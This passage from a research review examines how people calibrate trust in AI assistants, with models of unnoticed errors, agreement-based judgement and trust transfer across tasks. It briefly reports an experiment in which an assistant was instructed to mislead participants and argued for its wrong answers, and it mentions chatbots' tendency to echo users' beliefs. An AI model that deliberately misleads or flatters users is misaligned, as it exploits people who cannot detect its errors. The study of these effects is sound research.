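Participants also could not tell error from deception. After the first experiment they rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that the assistant's false statements were honest mistakes and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The unhelpful assistant scored 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for deception. The Beta model adds the same $w_f$ in either case, but the difference matters for later trust. A mistake about physics is weak evidence that the assistant will get the next question, on probability, wrong, whereas an assistant that is trying to mislead will probably do so on both.

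In these experiments, the participants who got no feedback were all students, nobody earned money for correct answers, and five short conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of use. The instruction to persuade is probably the biggest difference from ordinary use. GPT-4.5 defended its wrong answers as well as it could, while a chatbot that hasn't been told to defend a wrong answer may back down when the user objects. On the other hand, an assistant that is wrong every time should be easier to detect than one that is wrong one time in ten.

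### Judging advisors by agreement

Earlier studies had suggested that people could judge advisors without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), decision makers formed opinions of their advisors quickly, and advisors lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. In one task, as Jones and colleagues describe it, participants guessed the year of a historical event with help from an advisor who gave an estimate and a range. They relied more on the better advisors, although nobody told them the right year. They had several clues to how good an advisor was. An advisor who dates the US Constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know the answer, and neither does one who gives a range of nine centuries. A guess of 1778 might match something the participant half remembers.

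Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed a more general mechanism. People who can't check an advisor can still notice how often the advisor agrees with them, and give more weight to agreement on matters where they feel sure. If a person is right with probability $a$, an advisor is right with probability $b$, and their errors on a two-choice question are independent, they agree with probability

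$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

When a user and an advisor agree, either both are right or both are wrong. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is 80% accurate in 62% of cases, and with one who is 60% accurate in 54%. Agreement therefore helps the user judge accuracy, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement.

Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge 500 times which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. On most trials, participants had advice from four virtual advisors. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard nothing. The more accurate advisors had more influence in both groups, and feedback made no reliable difference to this.

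In a second experiment, the researchers varied agreement and accuracy separately. Participants without feedback rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, whether or not those advisors were more accurate, although accuracy still had a small effect on how much participants changed their answers. In a third experiment, three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed mainly when the participant felt sure, as someone with the same biases would. Participants rated this advisor highest when they received no feedback and lowest when they did.

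Agreement can also outweigh accuracy when people choose whom to ask. Jaquiery and Yeung's *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024) reports nine experiments in which participants got to know two advisors and then picked one for each question. Participants who had received feedback overwhelmingly picked an accurate advisor over an agreeable one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely from person to person.

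Lu and Yin found the same habit with a machine. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For the first 20 predictions, they chose cases in which most people feel confident and showed advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, the model's predictions matched the majority view in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All groups then saw identical advice on ten harder cases. Workers who had seen the most agreement were the most willing to switch to the model's predictions, including its wrong ones, and believed it was more accurate. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 workers how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases before showing them the harder ones. Past agreement then no longer had a significant effect on reliance.

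These findings are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues, whose participants could not use agreement to tell helpful assistants from unhelpful ones. Both kinds agreed with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations. Participants had been right on half of those questions and wrong on the other half, with high confidence either way. Putting $a = 0.5$ into the formula gives an agreement rate of 50% for any advisor. The dots task also gave participants 100 encounters with each advisor, enough to notice a modest difference in agreement, while the chatbot users had four. A chatbot can also explain away an answer that would look absurd as a bare number.

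Which experiment better reflects everyday use depends on what the user already knows. An accountant who asks about tax can compare the answer with their own opinion, and will gradually learn how good the assistant is. A person who asks because they have no idea is closer to $a = 0.5$, or has no answer to compare. Even the accountant's comparison fails if the assistant shares their misconceptions or tends to echo what they seem to believe. Jaquiery and Yeung warn that advice tailored to a person's existing beliefs leads to too much trust, and chatbots have a known tendency to agree with their users.

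### What the Beta model predicts when errors go unnoticed

The Beta model can take in unnoticed errors if its counts record what the user perceives. Let $r$ be the share of the assistant's answers that are correct, $h$ the share of correct answers that the user accepts as correct, and $d$ the detection rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that the user notices. The user perceives a success when they accept a correct answer or miss a wrong one, so the perceived success rate is

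$$q = r\,h + (1-r)(1-d)$$

In the long run, trust settles where it would for a machine with a visible success rate of $q$:

$$\hat{t}_\infty = \frac{w_s\,q}{w_s\,q + w_f\,(1-q)}$$

The agreement formula is a special case in which the user judges a two-choice answer only by whether it matches their own. Such a user accepts correct answers and detects wrong ones at the same rate, which is their own accuracy $a$.

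If the assistant is right 70% of the time, and the user accepts 95% of its correct answers and notices 20% of its errors, then $q = 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.905$. With $w_s = 1$ and $w_f = 2$, trust tends to $0.905/(0.905 + 0.19)$, or 0.83. If the same user saw every outcome, trust would tend to only 0.54. Missed errors raise trust by more than the heavier weight on failures lowers it, so trust ends up above the assistant's accuracy. If the user noticed about 47% of errors, trust would match accuracy, but only by coincidence.

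These values of $h$ and $d$ are plausible for the students who received no feedback. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the assistant disagreed with participants half the time. When it disagreed, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was correct and 53% of the time if it was wrong. If they always accepted its answer when it agreed with them, $h$ was about 0.9 and $d$ a little over 0.2.

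The next table shows how weakly trust then responds to the assistant's real quality.

| Share of answers correct ($r$) | Final trust if the user sees every outcome | Perceived success rate ($q$) with $h = 0.95$, $d = 0.2$ | Final trust at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

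This user's trust would still be 0.67 if the assistant were never right. Each extra point of accuracy raises $q$ by only $h + d - 1$, here 0.15 of a point. If the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so that $h + d = 1$, accuracy has no effect on trust. In the last row, the user trusts an excellent assistant slightly too little because they reject one correct answer in twenty.

The formula also implies that we can't tell from trust ratings how many errors a user is missing. Take a second assistant that is right 90% of the time, with a user who accepts 95% of its correct answers and notices half its errors. Its perceived success rate is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905$, the same as the first assistant's. If outcomes are independent, the two users see statistically identical sequences of successes and failures. Their trust ratings will therefore look alike throughout,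 and collecting more of them won't help. Yet 24% of the first assistant's answers are wrong without the user noticing, compared with 5% of the second's.

To separate $r$ from $d$, a researcher needs an independent score for each answer and a record of how the user judged it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation for reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure how often people follow a system that disagrees with them, then calculate two losses, one from following it too often or too rarely and one from following it in the wrong cases. People who follow it equally often can differ greatly in the second loss. The calculation requires the true answer and each person's prediction before seeing the advice, and ordinary chat logs contain neither.

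Missed errors also bias estimates of the model's parameters. Suppose a researcher knows that the assistant is right 70% of the time, sees trust settle at 0.83, and assumes that the user saw every outcome. The researcher would estimate the ratio of $w_f$ to $w_s$ at about 0.49 and conclude that the user forgives failures easily, when the user actually weighs each failure they notice twice as heavily as a success.

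### Checking only some of the answers

Users can get some feedback by checking answers, but few check everything, and the answers they choose are rarely a fair sample. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, and a user looks up whatever seems odd, which leads them to check half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the correct ones. Suppose also that every check is accurate. Out of 100 answers, the user checks 15 wrong ones and 7 correct ones, and leaves 78 unchecked.

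The effect on trust depends on how the user treats those 78 answers. If the user counts them as successes, the user perceives 85 successes and 15 failures, and trust tends to 0.74. If the user ignores them, only 7 successes and 15 failures remain, and trust tends to 0.19. The same checks could therefore leave the user trusting the assistant far too much or far too little. The results without feedback suggest that people lean towards counting unchecked answers as successes, although those participants could not look anything up.

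Checking a random sample of answers avoids the problem, provided the user counts only those answers. Even if they check just one in ten, on average 70% of the checked answers will be right. Trust will then tend to 0.54, as it would if they checked every answer, but will take ten times as long to get there.

The evidence is also one-sided because a user may learn whether an answer was right only by acting on it. A programmer who applies a suggested fix soon learns if it fails, but one who distrusts the assistant and writes their own fix never learns whether the suggestion would have worked. Excessive trust therefore tends to produce the evidence that could correct it, at least where failures are visible, while a user who has stopped following the assistant's advice out of excessive distrust has no new successes to add to $\alpha$.

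### Keeping the rule and changing its input

A defender of the old models could accept all of this and reply that the update rule is sound and only its input is wrong. Trust has always depended on perceived outcomes, which happened to match actual outcomes in the drone experiments. On this view, researchers should keep the Beta model but update it with the successes and failures that the user believes occurred. The derivation above does this, and it explains why a bad record mattered only when users received feedback.

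A finding about participants who received no feedback complicates the reply. They rejected almost half of the unhelpful assistant's claims when it argued against their own answers, yet in the fifth conversation they followed it as readily as others followed the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, users can reject an answer without counting it as a failure, and their trust changes only when they count it as one.

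The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the Beta model predicts only a small effect here. If participants counted each rejected answer as a failure and every other answer as a success, the rejection rates from the second experiment would put the example user's trust after four conversations at 0.74 with the helpful assistant and 0.65 with the unhelpful one. With 50 people in the first group and 35 in the second, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of that size, though there was no sign of one in the third experiment either. Participants in the second experiment did notice some difference, since they said afterwards that the helpful assistant had made fewer errors.

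Changing the input also makes data collection harder, because a researcher can't observe perceived successes directly and would have to ask the user after each answer whether it was right. Asking may prompt people to look harder, which would raise the detection rate the researcher wanted to measure. Detection may also depend on trust. If people who trust an assistant more read its answers less carefully, $d$ falls as trust rises. An assistant whose first mistakes come late would then keep more trust than one with the same record but earlier mistakes, whereas the order makes no difference in the Beta model.

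The linear model from Williams and colleagues, which has separate coefficients for good and poor performance, partly solves the problem by allowing intermittent observation. Under event-triggered sampling, the system sends the supervisor an update only when its status differs noticeably from the last report. With a threshold of five points, for example, a search team last reported at 80% would send nothing until it reached 75% or 85%. The model samples the supervisor's trust the same way, which reduces the need for regular questionnaires.

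This works because the system can measure its own performance, so the supervisor can infer that little has changed while no update arrives. A chatbot that has invented a court ruling usually has no such measurement, so the user can't infer anything from the lack of an update. The method could suit a coding assistant whose work is tested automatically, since it could notify the user whenever the share of passed tests changes. But no instrument could trigger an update for a question about why a friend has gone silent or what caused a war.

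## One system used for many kinds of task

A user who notices an error still has to decide which tasks it is evidence about. Suppose an assistant drafts good emails but gets a long sum wrong. The user might trust it less for sums, for anything involving numbers, or for everything. The Beta model allows only the last, because it uses one pair of counts to describe trust in the whole assistant.

Suppose 95% of the assistant's emails are good and 50% of its sums are right, and the user sees every outcome and weighs successes and failures equally. If 80% of requests are for emails, trust tends to 0.86, which is too low for emails and far too high for sums. If the user then starts on a tax return and 80% of requests are for sums, trust falls towards 0.59, although the assistant is no worse at either task. A researcher who saw only the trust ratings might conclude that the assistant had got worse.

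Separate counts for each task would fix this, since trust would settle at 0.95 for emails and 0.50 for sums. But results on one task would then have no effect on trust in a new one. A user who has watched the assistant get ten sums wrong would start with the same trust in its currency conversions as someone who has never seen it do arithmetic. There is also no fixed list of tasks to count. Writing an email about what each guest owes for a shared holiday, for example, is partly a sum. Most narrow categories would contain only one or two results, while broad ones would have the same problem as a single number.

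### How trust spread between a robot's tasks

A better model would allow for trust transfer, in which experience with one kind of task changes trust in another. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, measured it with 32 people and two machines. One was a mobile robot with an arm, which picked up objects such as a plastic cup or a lemon and found its way to the door or around obstacles in a laboratory that resembled a studio apartment. The other was a self-driving car in virtual reality, which parked, merged into traffic and handled junctions and roundabouts.

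Participants first sorted each machine's 12 tasks into four groups, by kind and by difficulty. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three of the tasks. Then they watched it either succeed or fail at two tasks from one group, and rated the same three tasks again. One of the rated tasks came from the same group as the demonstrations, one was of the same kind but a different difficulty, and one was of the other kind but the same difficulty. The failures were mild, such as the robot failing to grasp an object or the car missing its parking space.

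After the household demonstrations, trust in a task of the same kind differed from trust in the task participants had watched by only 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other kind. The demonstrations also changed trust more in tasks of the same kind. Soh and colleagues report that trust in the other kind changed too, but the evidence for this is weaker because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. Random differences between two ratings would therefore also produce an average above zero.

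Task difficulty also affected how trust transferred, at least after successes. When the car had succeeded, trust in the demonstrated task differed from trust in an easier task by 1.25 points and from trust in a harder one by 2.43. People who had seen a difficult manoeuvre go well expected easy ones to go well too, but seeing an easy one succeed did little to raise their trust in difficult ones. After failures, distrust seemed to transfer more from easy tasks to hard ones than the reverse, though this difference was not statistically significant. One participant reasoned that a robot that could not get around a stationary object would not be able to follow a moving one.

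Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the machine. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the demonstrations, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other kind. The general rating therefore mostly reflected people's trust in the tasks they had just seen. Similarly, someone who rates their trust in a chatbot after using it for emails all morning may be rating only how far they trust it with emails.

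The study was short, with two demonstrations per machine, and sorting the tasks by kind beforehand may have encouraged participants to think in those terms.

### Trust as a function over tasks

To model these results, Soh and colleagues replaced the single level of trust with a function $\tau_t(x)$, which gives the person's trust at time $t$ in the machine's ability to do task $x$. Each task is a point in a space, and similar tasks lie close together. Observing the machine do one task changes the person's trust in its ability to do that task and, to a lesser extent, similar tasks.

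One way to do this is with a Gaussian process. This treats the machine's ability at every possible task as a set of normally distributed quantities, any two of which may be correlated. In the version that Soh and colleagues used, the covariance between two tasks falls with the distance between them:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')\right)$$

The matrix $M$, estimated from people's ratings, determines which differences between tasks matter. The value of $k$ is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 for very different ones.

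Two tasks are enough to show how the update works. Let A be writing emails and B doing sums. The user's uncertainty about the assistant's ability at each has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.6. Ability here is on an unlimited scale, which a further function converts to a trust level between 0 and 1. The user sees one result $y$ on task A. A single result is an imperfect guide to ability, so it includes random noise with a variance of 1. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the user's expectations beforehand and $y$ is one unit below $m_A$, the expectations change by

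$$\Delta m_A = \frac{1}{1+1}\,(y-m_A) = -0.5, \qquad \Delta m_B = \frac{0.6}{1+1}\,(y-m_A) = -0.3$$

The numerator is the covariance between the task the user saw and the task in question, and the denominator is the total variance of the result. One disappointing email lowers trust in the assistant's emails by 0.5 and in its sums by 0.3, although the user has not seen it do any sums.

Both of the unsatisfactory models are special cases of this one. When the correlation is 1, every result changes trust in both tasks equally, as if trust were a single number, and when it is 0, each task has a separate record.

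The model also tracks how sure the user is. The disappointing email reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5 for emails, but only to 0.82 for sums. Even unlimited emails would leave the variance for sums at 0.64, because performance on emails only partly predicts performance on arithmetic. A simpler scheme, which adds 0.6 of each email's usual weight to the Beta model's counts for sums, has no such limit. After a thousand emails, those counts would be so large that the first wrong sum would hardly change the user's trust. In the Gaussian model, a first sum one unit below expectation would still lower trust in sums by 0.39, compared with 0.5 for someone with no experience of the assistant.

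The basic Gaussian model, however, can't reproduce the effect of difficulty. If an easier task and a harder task are equally similar to the one that succeeded, the expected ability rises equally for both. Soh and colleagues found that the model worked better when each user started with two imagined past experiences, one good and one bad, whose positions in the task space were estimated from the data. Trust then starts lower for tasks near the bad experience, and new successes have to offset its effect.

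They tested how well several models predicted the ratings, first for people and then for tasks left out when fitting the models. They represented each task as an average of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
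|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One number with linear updates | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Plain Gaussian process | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Gaussian process with imagined experiences | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| The same with a neural network added | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

Soh and colleagues conclude that modelling how trust transfers between tasks improves predictions. But for new people, the plain Gaussian process did little or no better than a model that treats trust as a single number, and most of the improvement came with the imagined experiences. The comparison doesn't include a model that gives each task its own starting level of trust but has no transfer between tasks, so some of the gain may reflect that people trust a machine more for some tasks before seeing it do anything.

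The "new" tasks were also similar to familiar ones, such as a task with a lemon when the model already had data on one with an apple. When tasks differ more from the familiar ones, similar wording is a poor guide to how similar they are. After a success at avoiding obstacles and a failure to pick up a lemon, the model predicted plausible trust levels of 0.86 in the robot's ability to go to the table and 0.61 in its ability to pick up a banana, but it also predicted 0.83 for navigating to the moon.

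### Generalizing from one answer to another question

Chatbot users make similar inferences over a much wider range of tasks. After seeing a language model's answer to one question, a person forms a belief about whether it will answer another correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these inferences the human generalization function.

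Online participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and covered subjects from law and moral philosophy to arithmetic. In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most answers did not change participants' estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and used it to choose most of the pairs for the main survey. In the resulting 18,972 judgements, people revised their estimates much more often than they would have with random pairs.

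Whether two questions belong to the same task only partly predicts whether an answer to one will change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues scored predictions of these changes on 492 test pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule based only on whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same one of the 79 tasks raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which was given the text of the questions, scored 0.81. BERT predicted, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a correct answer about a television comedy would not change their expectations about arithmetic. Across random pairs, its predicted chance of a change in belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one. This resembles negativity bias, though it concerns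 how often beliefs change rather than by how much.

These generalizations can make a more capable model worse to use. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. Users of the first model notice its limits and ask it only for arithmetic. Users of the second conclude that it is good at mathematics and ask it to do all three. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one $-c$, and that users ask one question of each kind they trust the model with. The first model is then worth 1 to its user and the second $2-c$. If $c > 1$, the second model is worse for its user, even though it can do everything the first can.

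Vafa and colleagues tested eight models of the time for this effect, using BERT to estimate whether people would expect each model to answer correctly. A model scores higher when people trust it on questions it gets right and doubt it on questions it gets wrong. Wrong answers count for more when users need more certainty before using a model. For users who need to be 50% sure, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest (0.466). For users who need to be 99% sure, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379).

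All eight models are long out of date, and the reversal is also less dramatic than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted, on average, that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. It doesn't reflect how many questions the model got wrong, and GPT-4 got fewer wrong. According to BERT's estimates, people gave both models a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions they got wrong. The evidence that people fail to foresee a model's errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that a better model makes this worse.

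### Human difficulty as a guide to AI difficulty

The single-variable calculus example depends on the assumption that a system that can do a hard task can also do an easier one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. People assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for an AI, and they use each result to judge the AI's general ability.

Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak one gets 70% and 10%. Bayes' rule then gives the following beliefs after a single answer.

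| What the user sees | Belief that the assistant is strong | Expected success on a hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Easy question right | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Easy question wrong | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Hard question right | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Hard question wrong | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Failure at an easy task and success at a hard one are the most informative results. The Beta model adds the same $w_f$ for every failure, so its weights would have to depend on the task to reproduce this pattern. Inferring the assistant's ability from these results is misleading unless the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the assistant.

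Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. They asked 911 participants to predict how ChatGPT would do and 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. Both groups expected less success on problems that were harder for people, but expectations fell only about half as steeply for ChatGPT. Participants also lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and gained more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. The version of ChatGPT they were judging got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people. Current models are far better at school mathematics, but people may still judge them by human difficulty.

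The same habit affects how people react to answers that miss the point. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real errors by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some errors were understandable, like answering a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where in the car to install it. Others were strange, like answering the same question with the best brand of baby food. Parents' confidence in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after strange errors than after understandable ones, even though other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Overall, 95% of the chatbot's answers were helpful, one of the researchers told the podcast Colloquy.

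*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, found much less sign of projection. In it, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. More failures lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But the average was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

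This result does not show that people ignored difficulty, because the comparison averages bids across simple and complex diagrams. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged. The pattern was also easy to learn, because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, with the failures at one end. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly.

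On a questionnaire in the same study, failures on simple diagrams did hurt participants' expectations of what AI could do for them more than failures on complex diagrams. In an unplanned analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, while better-informed participants did not. People may therefore fall back on projection when they know little about a system, and if so, they should do so less as they learn more.

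### Trust by task in surveys

People who use chatbots in daily life report different levels of trust for different tasks. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science, for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.05 for summarising, 3.02 for explaining and 3.01 for coding, but 2.52 for problem-solving, 2.22 for entertainment and 2.19 for finding sources.

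Students also rated their overall trust in ChatGPT, which correlated only weakly with their trust in it for particular tasks. The strongest correlation was 0.31, for finding sources, and the correlation for summarising was close to zero. The average overall rating was about 3.2, higher than the average for any of the 11 tasks, although this comparison is rough because the survey labelled the scales slightly differently. If overall trust were an average of trust in separate tasks, the correlations should be stronger.

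Trust in a system for a given task also seems to depend on the consequences of an error, as well as on beliefs about the system's ability. One computer science student said he trusted ChatGPT for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". A failed fix is easy to notice and does little harm. One respondent to the survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* trusted the information completely when errors were acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. A space of tasks arranged only by similarity of subject would not represent this difference, because it would put two requests for a summary of the same contract at the same point, even if one was made out of curiosity and the other before signing.

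### Do users have one overall impression after all?

Surveys and single demonstrations may exaggerate how much people's trust in an assistant differs from task to task. A user who makes dozens of kinds of request can hardly keep track of how well the assistant handles each one, and might rely on a general sense of how good it is. If so, a single number would describe the user's trust well, even if the assistant's performance varied too much across tasks to be summarized that way.

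The best evidence for this comes from Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. It was right 30% of the time about grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task. After each round, they saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Those who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

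Biswas and colleagues infer that users form a global impression of the assistant, and they call the carry-over a bias on the grounds that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. Both conclusions are too strong. If users applied a single rating to every task, all 10 points would carry over. Starting afresh is rational only if ability at one task is no evidence of ability at another. In the Gaussian model, with a correlation of 0.3 between tasks and equal uncertainty about each, a rational user would carry over 3 of every 10 points.

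Some of the link probably doesn't come from experience, because people who trust machines in general tend to give high estimates for every task. In this study, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with starting estimates 8.4 points higher. But general trust can't explain the whole link, because the assistant's accuracy on the previous task, which depended on the order the researchers had assigned, also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left out the participant's own previous estimate.

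*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured the structure of these beliefs more directly in an earlier experiment. Its 203 participants answered sets of 12 quiz questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they guessed how many questions an AI or another person had answered correctly, and two thirds of them then saw the true score. Among those who saw the scores, a model with a separate ability for each topic predicted later guesses about the AI better than a model with one ability. The improvement was modest. The separate abilities made each actual guess about 10% more probable than the one-ability model did, and that model had already made it about twice as probable as random guessing would.

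Participants also believed that an AI's abilities were more closely linked than a person's, although Kelly and colleagues had chosen AIs and people with similar scores on each topic. When a weak AI did worse than expected in the first round, participants lowered their guesses about it on all four topics. They had already underestimated it in mathematics and video games, so the carry-over made their guesses on those topics less accurate. Some people in the hallucination survey described an even broader reaction. After seeing one invented answer, a participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

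The pilot survey by Vafa and colleagues seems to conflict with this, since most answers had no effect on beliefs about other questions, but its participants saw only one answer, whereas those of Biswas and colleagues saw ten. In the Gaussian example with the correlation reduced to 0.3, one result a unit below expectation lowers trust in the other task by 0.15, while ten such results lower it by 0.27. People may well report a small change as no change. The survey's random pairs also included questions much further apart than cities and art history.

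A more flexible version of the overall-impression view is the one-ability model of Kelly and colleagues, which allows some sets of questions to be harder than others, as human projection does. A user with only one belief about an assistant's ability could then trust it more for emails than for sums because sums seem harder. This would explain differences between tasks in a survey. But trust in every task would rise and fall together, so the user could never learn that the assistant is better than people at one thing and worse at another.

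Most people can learn this in the right conditions. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Problems that were easy for people were coloured blue, and hard ones were green. Humans got 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones right, while the AI got 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who should do each colour from then on. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% chose it for both colours, as a belief in one general ability would suggest. But 55% made the best choice, using the AI only for the green problems, and this rose to 73% when the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box". Chatbot users don't have coloured labels, so they have to work out the kinds of task for themselves, often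 from answers that nobody has checked.

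## A system that changes while it is being used

A user may learn that an assistant writes good emails but gets sums wrong, then find that neither is true any more because the company has replaced the model. The drone and memory experiments kept each machine's error rate fixed, but the error rate of a product like ChatGPT can change while its name stays the same.

### What can change under one name

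The most obvious change is a new model version. Some are announced, as when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. But according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers also make unannounced updates to a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that other programs use to reach it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

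The model can also change within a conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes a post explaining that the system may switch models mid-chat when the topic becomes sensitive or emotional. The user then forms a single impression of several models, and which model answers depends on the topic.

When an assistant remembers things about its users, its reliability depends partly on who is using it. An assistant that has stored a user's nut allergy will give that user better recipes than before, and one that has stored a false fact will give worse ones, even though the model is the same. Adding a tool changes reliability only on some tasks. With a calculator, an assistant may stop getting sums wrong but write emails no differently. There are few studies of how memory or tools affect trust, and most of the evidence is about changes in model version.

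Finally, the same model can answer the same question differently on two tries.

### The same question, a different answer

The Beta model can handle randomness, since a detector with 80% reliability also errs unpredictably. But average reliability leaves out a difference that matters to chatbot users, because they can ask the same question again. Suppose one assistant always fails on the same 3% of questions, while another has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question. Both are right 97% of the time. If a user asks every question four times, the first assistant is right all four times on 97% of questions and the second on only 89%. Users can learn which questions to avoid with the first assistant but not with the second, though they can catch many of the second's errors by asking twice.

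In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency of 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

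Everyday answers are probably more consistent than these figures suggest, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. If people judge machines by how hard a task is for humans, as Dreyfuss and Raux found, such failures should damage trust especially badly.

Most users see one answer and never learn that the next might differ. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a single GPT-4 answer to a question and two sets of ten answers, in varying order. The questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily miss one. In interviews, several participants took agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that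 after getting the same main answer every time, "I wouldn't even check Google". Disagreement often had the opposite effect, but one participant who saw varied answers about who invented the lightbulb concluded that the system was "really knowledgeable".

Agreement among answers can mislead, as it does with human advisors. One question was which of three women had an elder brother. In one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family according to the question, so a user who followed the majority would have been wrong.

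### Why levelling off becomes a fault

It makes sense for trust in a fixed machine to level off as results accumulate, since a hundred results are better evidence than five. After a change of version, the old results are evidence about the previous version rather than the one now in use.

Suppose a user weighs successes and failures equally, with $w_s = w_f = 1$, and has reached $\alpha = 80$ and $\beta = 20$, so trust is 0.80. A new version is right 95% of the time, and the user sees every result. After $n$ more answers, expected trust is

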